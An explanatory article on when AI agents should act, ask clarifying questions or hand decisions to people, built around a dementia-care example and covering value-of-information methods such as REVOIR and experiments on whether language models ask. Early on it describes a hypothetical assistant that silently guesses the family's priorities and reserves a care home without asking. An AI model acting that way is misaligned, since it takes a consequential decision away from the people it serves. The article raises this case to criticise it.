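# Clarifying questions and full handover when an AI system is unsure what people value

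## Acting, asking and handing over when instructions leave values open

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf often receives an instruction that leaves open what the person cares about. Value deferral is the practice of letting a person settle, partly or wholly, a question of what is wanted or what is right that the system cannot settle itself. It has two main forms. The system can ask a clarifying question, a request for one piece of information, and then make the decision. Or it can make a full handover, in which the person makes the whole decision and the system carries it out or accepts it. Designers of office software worked on this choice in the 1990s. It now arises for language model agents, programs that use a large language model to search, write to people, buy things and change files, often without a person approving each step.

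### One instruction, four responses

A daughter tells such an assistant to "arrange good care for my father". He lives alone, has begun to forget things and has fallen in the kitchen. The assistant can compare providers, write to them and sign a contract in her name, and it finds two workable arrangements. In one, the father moves to a residential home with staff on duty day and night. In the other, he stays in his own house, carers visit morning and evening, and he goes out alone when he likes. The residential home is safer, but he would have more independence in his own house, and the assistant does not know which of the two the family puts first.

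Families struggle with this conflict. Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues (2021), in *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, interviewed ten people who looked after relatives with dementia, and all of them thought both values important. As the illness advanced, their views increasingly differed from those of the person they cared for. Some locked the person in the house, while others accepted the wandering because they thought the loss of dignity worse. In some families the relatives disagreed among themselves. Professionals can also disagree with the person in their care. *Misalignments of values and preferences* describes carers who want monitoring technology for safety and older people who would rather stay independent and let ageing take its course, and the words "good care" could describe either preference.

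Suppose the assistant acts on its best guess. Because the daughter mentioned the fall but not the house, it infers that safety comes first and reserves the room. If the guess is right, the family has saved itself a chore. If it is wrong, the father loses his house because of a priority nobody in the family held, and the daughter may never learn there was a choice.

It could instead ask her a narrow question: if he cannot have both, does it matter more that he stays in his own house or that someone is always there? She says he should stay in his house. The assistant then picks the agency, sets the visiting hours, decides whether to add a fall alarm, and signs.

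The assistant could instead tell the family that the choice of arrangement is theirs. It might say only that, or it might make a handover with a report, adding what it has found out about vacancies, prices and how quickly help could reach the house. The family talks it over and may well choose something no one had listed, such as the father moving in with his son. The assistant then arranges it.

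Last, it could do nothing. The father would then go on living alone without help, which is also a care arrangement, but probably one nobody would have picked.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early program that used three of these responses. LookOut, developed at Microsoft Research, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it waited, asked the user, or tried to fill in the appointment. Waiting did little harm because it left the decision with the user, who could still make the calendar entry without help. The daughter, however, believes the assistant is at work and does not know that there is anything to decide, so the assistant does not hand the decision over to her by staying silent.

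DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent makes a tool call or commits a change, it has also chosen not to ask for guidance. (Research on automated workflows usually calls a full handover of one case "escalation".) When the assistant reserved the room, it made a decision about the father and another about who should decide for him.

### Telling a question from a handover

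Four tests separate the two forms of value deferral.

| Test | Clarifying question | Full handover |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws up the options? | The system | The person, who may use the system's list or ignore it |
| Who makes the final choice? | The system | The person |
| What information passes each way? | A question goes out and one piece of information comes back | The case goes out, with or without a report; a decision comes back |
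| What may the system do afterwards? | Whatever it judges best in light of the answer | Carry out or accept the decision |

The second test matters most. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents can estimate and use their own uncertainty, likewise distinguishes clarification, in which the agent "retains control" and seeks information that can resolve an ambiguity, from deferral, which brings in another decision-maker.

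An assistant can use the same words to ask a clarifying question or to hand over the decision. Suppose it asks the daughter, "Should he move into the residential home?" and she says yes. The assistant treats her yes as strong evidence, weighs it against her earlier complaints about the price of such homes, and books visiting carers instead. She has answered a question, but she would have made the decision only if her yes had bound the assistant. She can't tell the difference until the assistant acts, which seems a good reason for it to tell her beforehand whether her answer will be binding.

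The fourth test also exposes this ambiguity in technical work. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes the standard way of passing cases to experts, in which a component called a router either uses the system's own prediction or picks an expert. If it picks an expert, the system uses the expert's answer unchanged, which is a full handover. A system that instead corrects the expert's answer, as the paper's title suggests it might, has only asked a question, even though it asked for a complete verdict.

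The third test shows what a question and a handover can each miss. A question draws out what the system thought to ask about. The daughter may know that her father was miserable during a hospital stay, or that a neighbour looks in every day, but a question about priorities gives her no particular reason to mention either. In a handover, she can act on this knowledge without putting it into words, but she may lack information the assistant has, which the report is meant to provide.

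Some exchanges fit more than one column. If the assistant offers the two arrangements and promises to book whichever she picks, she makes the final choice from options the assistant drew up. This is one of several forms between a question and a full handover.

### What the system is uncertain about

A short answer removes some kinds of uncertainty but not others. In the care case, the assistant may be unsure about the facts, what the instruction means, what the family prefers, or what is right.

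Whether the residential home has a free room is a question of fact, and the daughter probably doesn't know the answer, so the assistant should ring the home. Whether the father will fall again is also a question of fact, but nobody can tell the assistant the answer. Lin and colleagues similarly match the response to the cause of the uncertainty. They recommend a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and looking the fact up or deferring to someone better informed when a fact is missing. Asking users for facts they may not have tries their patience and leaves the fact missing.

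Uncertainty about meaning is the easiest to clear up. The daughter knows whether "arrange" means signing a contract or finding some possibilities, and she can easily say so. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, distinguish unclear tasks, which users can mostly repair by stating their intentions, from clear tasks that are missing a detail. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has no definite answer until someone names a country. The user may not have the missing detail either. A system that neither asks nor looks it up has two poor options. It can give a long, vague answer that covers every possibility, or it can silently fill the gap with its own assumption, as the assistant did when it reserved the room.

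Researchers divide uncertainty into epistemic, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric, which cannot be reduced. Lin and colleagues classify an underspecified instruction as aleatoric but recommend asking a question to resolve it, which seems to contradict the definition. Kirchhof and colleagues give a better account, in which the uncertainty is irreducible for a system that must answer from the text it is given but reducible for one that can ask. For choosing between asking and handing over, it is more useful to know whether the person has the answer than which kind of uncertainty is involved.

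Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, distinguish empirical uncertainty, about what is the case, from normative uncertainty, about what is desirable or what should be the case. For the assistant, the daughter's ranking of safety and independence is an empirical matter, a fact about her that she can report if she has one. For the daughter herself, the same matter may be normative. She may never have had to rank the two, and then a quick reply would not reflect a settled preference. She also speaks only for herself, and her brother may rank them the other way.

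Bradley and Drechsler add a third kind, modal uncertainty, which concerns what is possible. For example, the assistant may never have thought of the father moving in with his son. A question about the two known arrangements would reveal that option only by luck.

The normative category covers both what people want and what is right, and these can differ. Suppose the rest of the family agrees on a residential home with locked doors, but the father objects. The assistant now knows the facts and everyone's preferences, but it is still an open question whether the family may override him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reserves the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to doubt about facts that bear on a moral choice. If the daughter replies that it is right to override him, the assistant has learned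 her opinion, but it has learned about the moral question only to the extent that her opinion is good evidence.

Philosophers disagree about how people should act when they are morally uncertain. One proposal is to follow whichever moral theory one thinks most likely to be true. That can be reckless, because a slightly less likely theory may count the same act as a grave wrong. A second proposal weighs each theory by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. This requires a common scale for comparing, for instance, the harm of a broken hip under one theory with the violation of a right under another, and philosophers dispute whether one exists. Externalists hold that a person's beliefs about basic moral principles do not affect what that person ought to do. If they are right, the daughter's sincere report of her moral beliefs cannot settle what ought to happen to her father.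 She might still be the proper person to decide, but because of her standing in the matter, not the information in her answer.

Most experiments on asking and handing over concern preferences, plans or facts, and few concern moral values. Findings about which flight a user wants do not apply to moral questions such as whether a family may lock a door.

### Three formal models

Selective prediction, in which a system either answers or abstains, is the oldest and simplest model researchers use for these choices. Lin and colleagues trace it to the reject option that Chow described in 1970. Under Chow's rule, if a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a smaller penalty λ, the system answers when its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. The model does not include anyone to take over the cases the system declines. If an assistant abstains from choosing between the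 residential home and the visiting carers, its designers must still decide what happens next.

Learning to defer adds a person who decides the cases a model passes on. The idea dates from *Predict Responsibly* (2017), in which a model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, and on a pass an outside decision-maker's answer becomes the output of the whole system. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) likewise has the model either predict or defer "the decision to a downstream expert". Designers train the model on the errors of the combined system, so it has to adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses. Ideally, the model passes when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for consulting the expert. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to pass. If the assistant has no idea which of two agencies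 will still be short of staff next winter, and the family can't tell either, passing the matter on gains nothing. There is more reason to pass when the assistant is only mildly unsure how the father feels about his house, because the family knows far better.

This is a full handover by the four tests, but it is designed mostly for questions that have a right answer, which the expert can also get wrong. It fits preferences less well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's preference as the correct answer, so a case the system hands over requires some work from the person but carries no risk of error. That is reasonable when the daughter knows what she wants, but it doesn't account for a choice she later regrets.

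In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one payoff that depends on the person's preferences, which the machine does not fully know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this model, which it called CIRL, with a human and a robot as the players. The payoff is a function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, and the human knows these probabilities too.

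*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which the human acts, the robot observes the action and revises its probabilities, and then the robot acts. Let θ be the weight the daughter gives to independence relative to safety. When she forwards a brochure for stairlifts, the assistant raises its probability that she wants her father to stay in his house. Because both players receive the same payoff, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, and neither behaviour has to be specified as a separate goal. The human's best move also depends on what the robot currently believes. If the daughter can see that the assistant is leaning towards the residential home, she has more reason to send the brochure.

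Such a game needs no special rules for asking and handing over. A designer can include both among the robot's possible actions, alongside acting on a guess and waiting, and the robot takes whichever action it expects to raise the shared payoff most. This puts all four responses to the daughter's instruction on one scale, which neither of the other models does. However, the game makes the strong assumption that the human already knows the objective, so it does not fit a daughter who has not made up her mind or a divided family. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people whose payoffs may differ widely, and in one version the robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. People may then have a reason to mislead the robot. For example, a brother who favours the residential home does better if he exaggerates how much his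 father's safety matters to him.

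## How to calculate what a question is worth

An assistance game compares asking and acting on the same scale, but a designer still has to calculate the value of each. The value of acting is the payoff the assistant expects from the best available action. A question helps only if the answer leads the assistant to choose a better action. The expected improvement, before accounting for the drawbacks of asking, is called the value of information. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), and recent methods for language model agents apply it with few changes.

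### Pricing one question about the father's care

Suppose the assistant has read the daughter's messages and assigns a probability of 0.6 that she puts independence first and 0.4 that she puts safety first. The arrangement that fits her priority is worth 10, and the other is worth 0. If the assistant acts now, it should book the visiting carers, which have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the residential home.

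If the assistant asks and she answers truthfully, it books the arrangement she wants and the payoff is 10. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when agents should ask during long tasks, lists interruption and delay as downsides of asking. If these reduce the payoff by 1, asking yields 9, which is still more than 6.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the same reasoning for any number of wants and actions. Let b(θ) be the probability that the person wants θ, and U(θ, a) the payoff of action a if they do. The value of acting now is

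V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

After question q brings answer y, the assistant revises its probabilities to b_y and chooses again. It does not know beforehand which answer will come, so it weights each by its probability:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant finds the question q with the largest VoI(q) − c, where c is the penalty for asking. If that difference is above zero, it asks the question. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

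People also misread questions or answer in a hurry. Suppose the daughter's answer matches her real priority only 80% of the time. The table below multiplies each arrangement's payoff by the probability of getting that payoff. For example, the probability that she puts independence first and says so is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so that case adds 4.8 to the expected payoff of visiting carers.

| | She answers "independence" | She answers "safety" | Total |
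|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting carers | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Residential home | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

An assistant that follows her answer gets 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for asking. The question is still worth asking, but the net gain falls from 3 to 1. At 70% accuracy, the gain only just offsets the 1 subtracted for asking. At 60%, the answer is worthless even if nothing is subtracted, because the assistant should book the visiting carers whatever she says.

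The value of asking also depends on the assistant's starting probabilities. If it were 95% sure that she puts independence first, a truthful answer would be worth only 0.5, less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so it should act without bothering her. With these payoffs, asking is worthwhile only when the probability that she puts independence first is between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Why a free answer cannot hurt an ideal chooser

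The same table shows why the value of information is never negative. An assistant that decides before hearing the answer has to pick one row and take its total, while one that decides afterwards can pick the larger entry in each column. The second assistant could still pick the same row in both columns, so waiting for the answer cannot leave it worse off. The two results are equal only when one row is best in both columns, which means the answer would not change the decision.

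I. J. Good published this argument in 1967 in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less, if each is correct for the evidence behind it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through Good's proof and traces its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. Good's proof rests on the inequality

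Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

where f(j, k) is the entry for action j and answer k, as in the table.

The result holds under conditions that real assistants may not meet. Asking must impose no burden on the person, not even irritation. It must also not change the situation the question is about. If the question starts a quarrel between the daughter and her brother, the family may end up worse off than if the assistant had guessed. Finally, the assistant must update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action, and language models do neither reliably.

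Good's theorem has a more philosophical exception, which concerns choosers who have no exact probabilities. Someone might be willing to say only that the chance of independence coming first is between 40% and 70%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold in general for such people, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. A designer can avoid this problem by making the assistant state a single number, though that number may be more precise than the evidence justifies.

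### Uncertainty removed is not the same as value

Many methods choose questions by expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is 0 when one possibility is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer.

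Suppose the assistant has settled on visiting carers and finds four agencies that would do the job equally well. The daughter's favourite is equally likely to be any of them, and the payoff is 10 whichever the assistant books. Asking for her favourite yields 2 bits of information but is worth nothing, while asking whether independence or safety comes first yields 0.97 bits and is worth 4. An assistant that maximised information gain would therefore ask about the agencies. If booking her favourite added 0.2 to the payoff, asking about the agencies would be worth 0.15, still far too little to justify the question.

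Information gain doesn't depend on the stakes either. If the right arrangement were worth 100 instead of 10, the question about priorities would be worth 40 but would still yield 0.97 bits. An answer can also carry information without being useful. At 60% accuracy, the daughter's answer yields about 0.03 bits, even though it could never change the booking.

Information gain remains popular partly because calculating it requires only probabilities, not payoffs. It also makes sense when the system is learning preferences for many later decisions and cannot yet tell which of them the answer will affect. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with robots that learn how a person wants them to move by showing two movements and having the person pick the better one.

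An earlier method chose questions that would rule out as many hypotheses as possible. If the preferred speed might lie anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, that method would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical movements counts as a perfect question under the method's formula. Information gain avoids this mistake because it equals the robot's uncertainty about the reply minus the person's uncertainty when replying, so it favours questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot cannot predict. Robots using information gain learned faster in simulations, and people who tried it on a real robot found its questions easier.

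Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for asking from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. This keeps the robot from asking forever, but someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. A value-of-information rule puts the benefit of a question and the burden of asking it in the same unit from the start, although a designer must then estimate the payoffs.

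Researchers have used information gain as a reward for training language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated customers who give vague instructions to a shop's or an airline's agent. After the agent uses a tool, a separate model, the clarifier, can ask the customer a question. The expected information gain over every possible customer goal can't be computed, so the researchers reward the clarifier when an exchange raises the probability that the model assigns to the customer's true goal. The simulated customer reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn the reward by asking vague ones.

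Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised success rates by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task. In a test with one small clarifier, average success rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8% when the clarifier was trained with the information-gain reward. Training it on a judge's ratings of its questions instead lowered success to 13.2%, so questions that look good do not necessarily help. The uncertainty here is about what customers want done, meaning their preferences and plans.

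*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a reward that comes closer to the value of information. It measures how much the user's reply raises the probability a fixed model assigns to the correct final answer. A reply that is irrelevant to the answer therefore earns no reward, even if it reveals a lot about the user. A second reward teaches the model when to ask, with a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request and a penalty for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one.

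In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a figure from a company's accounts, but the table lists both 2018 and 2019, so the uncertainty is about what the user means. After training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct text. The same model after ordinary fine-tuning never asked for clarification and scored 0.581. The reward still does not account for stakes, because a wrong figure counts the same whether or not anyone would act on it.

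### Thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

LookOut, the 1990s scheduling program, had a third option besides asking and acting, which was to leave the user alone. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and let p be the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The expected utility of acting is then

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formula for doing nothing has the same shape. Plotted against p, each is a straight line, and the two cross at a threshold p*. Above p* the program should act, and below it the program should do nothing. Asking adds a third line. It usually lies below acting when the user does want the service, because the question was unnecessary, and above acting when the user does not. The single threshold then splits into two.

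Horvitz's argument does not depend on particular numbers, but an illustration helps.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these utilities, a program that cannot ask should act only when p is above 0.56. If it can ask, it should do nothing when p is below 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when p is above 0.78. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.75, doing nothing 0.6 and acting 0.5.

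The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar window is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz assigned utilities directly to a dialogue rather than deriving them from the possible answers. This works for a yes-or-no question whose answer settles the matter, but it doesn't help in choosing between several questions, which requires the formula for the value of information.

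Many later systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this with two versions of a guessing game. In one, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to choose one of 15 diagnoses, based on a patient's conversation with a doctor, for a reward of 10. An agent that is 80% confident in both versions could gain at most 0.2 from another question about the animal but up to 2 from one about the disease. If each question reduces the reward by 0.5, the agent should ask only about the disease, and no single confidence level would make it do so.

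They also tested users' preferences, with flight bookings and with shopping requests from which they had removed details such as size and colour. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question, the value-of-information rule did at least as well as the best competing method, even when they had tuned that method to the task. The rule's largest advantage when the penalty was high was 1.36 points of utility. To keep the calculations manageable, the agent asked only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

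### REVOIR, step by step

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to open questions and free-text answers. Its program, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game and uses a language model to estimate each quantity at every turn.

1. The language model reads the conversation and writes several guesses about what the user wants. It scores each guess for how well it fits the user's words, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
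2. The model proposes several questions. For each combination of question and guess, it writes the answer that a user with that intention would give.
3. After each simulated answer, the program revises the weights, drafts the action it would then take and scores the draft against the guesses. The average result, less the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
4. The program also drafts an action under its present weights and scores it in the same way, which gives the value of acting.
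5. If the value of asking is higher, the program puts its best question to the user. Otherwise it acts.

With the care example's numbers, REVOIR would compare 9 for asking with 6 for acting and ask the daughter. (The paper uses "value of information" for the value after the answer, before anyone subtracts the value of acting now. The decision is the same.)

In the question-answering experiment below, users set the penalty for a message by stating how many words they are willing to read and write. The penalty is 0 up to that limit and rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. A word limit is easier for users to specify than a penalty per question, but it doesn't account for how upsetting or awkward a short question might be.

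Good's guarantee covers a chooser that always finds the best action, whereas a language model drafts a few and keeps the best of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues work out how much this can cost. Suppose payoffs span a range D, and each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible action. With K drafts, the expected shortfall is at most

ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

Before counting the burden of asking, a question is sure to help if the ideal value of the answer exceeds the possible shortfall. In the care example, D is 10 and a truthful answer has an ideal value of 4. If each draft has an even chance of coming within 0.5 of the best plan, the possible shortfall is 5.25 with one draft and about 1.7 with three. Asking is therefore guaranteed to help with three drafts but not with one.

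REVOIR also allows for a user who can correct an action after seeing it. A correction gives the program information, just as an answer does, so the program adds the expected payoff of a second attempt to the value of acting. Suppose the assistant shows the daughter a draft booking for the visiting carers. With probability 0.6 the draft is right and the payoff is 10. Otherwise she corrects it, which reduces the payoff by 1 to 9. The expected payoff of showing the draft is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, slightly more than the 9 for asking first, because she has to step in only when the draft is wrong.

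The comparison depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If the wrong arrangement has already done harm worth more than 1.5 by the time she objects, asking first is better again. A draft booking does almost no harm, but moving the father out of his house probably does far more.

### Two experiments with REVOIR

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has several correct answers because there are several versions of the film. The uncertainty is about what the question means. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated a user who had one meaning in mind. The same model, under separate instructions, scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The researchers also built an otherwise identical copy of REVOIR that chose questions for their information gain instead of for how much they would improve the answer.

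With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions and reached its best score, 0.553, with 5.6 questions. The twin peaked at 0.540 with 5.3 questions. When the researchers lowered the penalty per question, the twin asked about nine, but its answers did not improve. This fits the theory, since the twin keeps asking until it is no longer uncertain, while REVOIR stops when further answers would no longer help.

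The gain over simpler methods was modest. The same model with an ordinary prompt to reason and then ask or answer scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, matching REVOIR at a similar number of questions while processing far less text. Taking the best of 20 attempts gave 0.564, higher than any REVOIR score, but used more than three times as much text as the REVOIR setting that used the most. REVOIR's advantage was clearer with larger models. With GPT-5.4-mini, the twin and a method with a fixed uncertainty threshold came close to REVOIR's score but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions.

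The researchers then let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. The table gives averages per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B at four of the seven word budgets they tried.

| Free words per message (assistant / user) | Questions when the first answer is final | Questions when the user can correct | Questions plus corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 3.07 |
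| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 2.40 | 3.63 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 3.85 |

REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget when it could expect corrections. The user's total number of interventions also fell, except at the smallest budget, where it rose slightly. The model with the ordinary prompt asked more questions, 4.5 instead of 3.8. REVOIR's scores were slightly higher than before, between 0.56 and 0.57.

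The scoring had a weakness: it did not penalise extra names. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite therefore beat the interactive methods without asking anything, by listing every actor who had played the part. Listing can be a reasonable reply to a factual question, but it does not help with the father's care, because the assistant cannot book every arrangement.

The second experiment is closer to value deferral because it involved personal preferences. In ADAPT, an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows results for users whose preferences did not appear in training or in the examples given to the model.

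| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who had appeared before, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and the fine-tuned model 44.1%. Across both groups of users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% and the fine-tuned model roughly 44%, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. The 58.8% figure overstates REVOIR's performance, because the examples in its prompt for returning users included the true preferences of the person it was serving.

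An ideal chooser would do at least as well with 22 answers as with two when asking carries no penalty, so the model that always asked must have used the answers poorly. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because that model asked questions as it cooked, whereas REVOIR asked all its questions before planning the whole meal.

REVOIR's success depends on how it estimates preferences as well as on its rule for deciding when to ask, because poor estimates make the calculated value of a question unreliable. The version behind these figures kept a separate probability for each possible preference, such as butter over oil. Another version used the same decision rule but weighed a handful of complete preference profiles. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than a model with an ordinary prompt.

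### What REVOIR leaves out

REVOIR looks one step ahead and assumes that it will act as soon as it has an answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a live-in carer would be worth 10, but only if the daughter can pay and the father will accept a stranger in the house, and each has a probability of 0.5. The assistant's fallback is the visiting carers, worth 6. If it asks about money and the answer is yes, the live-in carer is still worth only 5, so it would keep to the fallback, and the one-step value of the question is zero. The same is true of asking about the father first, so REVOIR would ask neither question. Yet after one yes the other question is worth 2, so a plan to ask both in turn has an expected gain of 1, not counting the burden of asking.

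All the users in these experiments were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to judge whether the final answers in logged conversations would have satisfied them, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. The people were more lenient, accepting 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, so real users might correct the assistant less often. The researchers also tried a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", and REVOIR kept most of its advantage. Neither check involved people making decisions that mattered to them, and the experiments did not cover moral values.

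REVOIR can only ask a question or act. The assistance game behind it would allow a third option, letting the daughter take over the whole decision, but REVOIR never estimates what that would be worth. It would ask her a question even if she knew things about her father that none of its guesses include.

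## Whether language models ask, and whether they ask about what matters

In REVOIR, a program built around the language model compares asking with acting at every turn. Many assistants have no such program, so the model itself decides whether to ask. To ask a useful question, it must notice that a request leaves something unspecified, choose to ask instead of guessing, and pick a question whose answer would change what it does. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

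### Noticing that a request is ambiguous

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured separately whether models notice that a question is ambiguous and whether they ask about it. They drew 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which annotators marked the questions that have several reasonable answers. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models labelled each question as ambiguous or clear in one test and simply had to answer it in another.

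Most of the models labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. This probably overstates how well they notice ambiguity, because they did worse on the clear questions, often calling them ambiguous too. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, labelling roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Wikipedia passages about the topic did not help the models spot ambiguity. The passages mostly made them more willing to call a question clear, apparently because they now had an answer.

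Whether a model can notice an ambiguity also depends on what it knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has never encountered the 1967 film can give only one answer. The researchers therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can produce.

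Their program, CircleClar, estimates model ambiguity in three steps.

1. The model lists every plausible answer, several times over.
2. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer would be right, for instance by adding the year of the film.
3. It answers each rewritten question several times. The program keeps an answer only if the model reliably comes back to it.

The last step removes many answers the model had invented, though it cannot catch mistakes the model makes consistently. CircleClar then abstains if no answer survives, answers if one does, and asks if several do. In most settings, with models as recent as GPT-5.5, this procedure made the right choice more often than the model did when choosing directly. Putting the abstain, answer or ask rule in the model's prompt hardly helped, so models seem to need to write out the alternatives before they can act on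 them.

The rule defines the right choice in terms of the answers a model can actually produce, which is a doubtful standard for an assistant acting on someone's behalf. A model that knows only the 2016 film would confidently name Scarlett Johansson to a user who meant the cartoon. Likewise, an assistant that had thought only of the residential home would find nothing to ask the daughter. The rule also doesn't account for the stakes.

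### Choosing to ask

When the models Su and Cardie tested were given the questions to answer rather than label, typically more than 95% of their replies contained an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding the Wikipedia passages made such requests even rarer.

Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters reward replies that look helpful, which teaches models not to express uncertainty. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they instructed the models to answer. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

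A low rate of asking is not necessarily a fault. People often don't ask about ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations between pairs of people playing Minecraft, in which an architect described a target structure that only they could see and a builder placed the blocks. The builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase such as "the red end" referred to. They asked about missing details of the task ("what color blocks?"), or they placed the blocks and then checked with "like that?"

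The researchers then had language models take the builder's place. Annotators had marked 16 ambiguous references to objects. The human builders had asked about none of them, while Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five. The models never used the "like that?" strategy, which works well when a wrong block is quick to remove. For the same reason, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct it. But this can still go wrong, as when one builder guessed incorrectly what "the previous one" meant and had to redo the work.

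The models were prompted to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so these counts show what they can ask. Madge and colleagues also conclude that models trained or prompted to reason step by step ask more questions. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama 2's count from 276 to as many as 327. But the small Llama 3.2, which they count among the reasoning models, asked only 278, so model size may explain part of the pattern. They did not measure whether the questions would have helped.

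Newer models still have trouble when it is unclear how a program should behave, for example in unusual cases. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests coding agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that methods which leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Another method has the model write several versions of a program and asks a question whenever they behave differently, but this produces many unnecessary questions.

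### What developers tell their models, and what agents do

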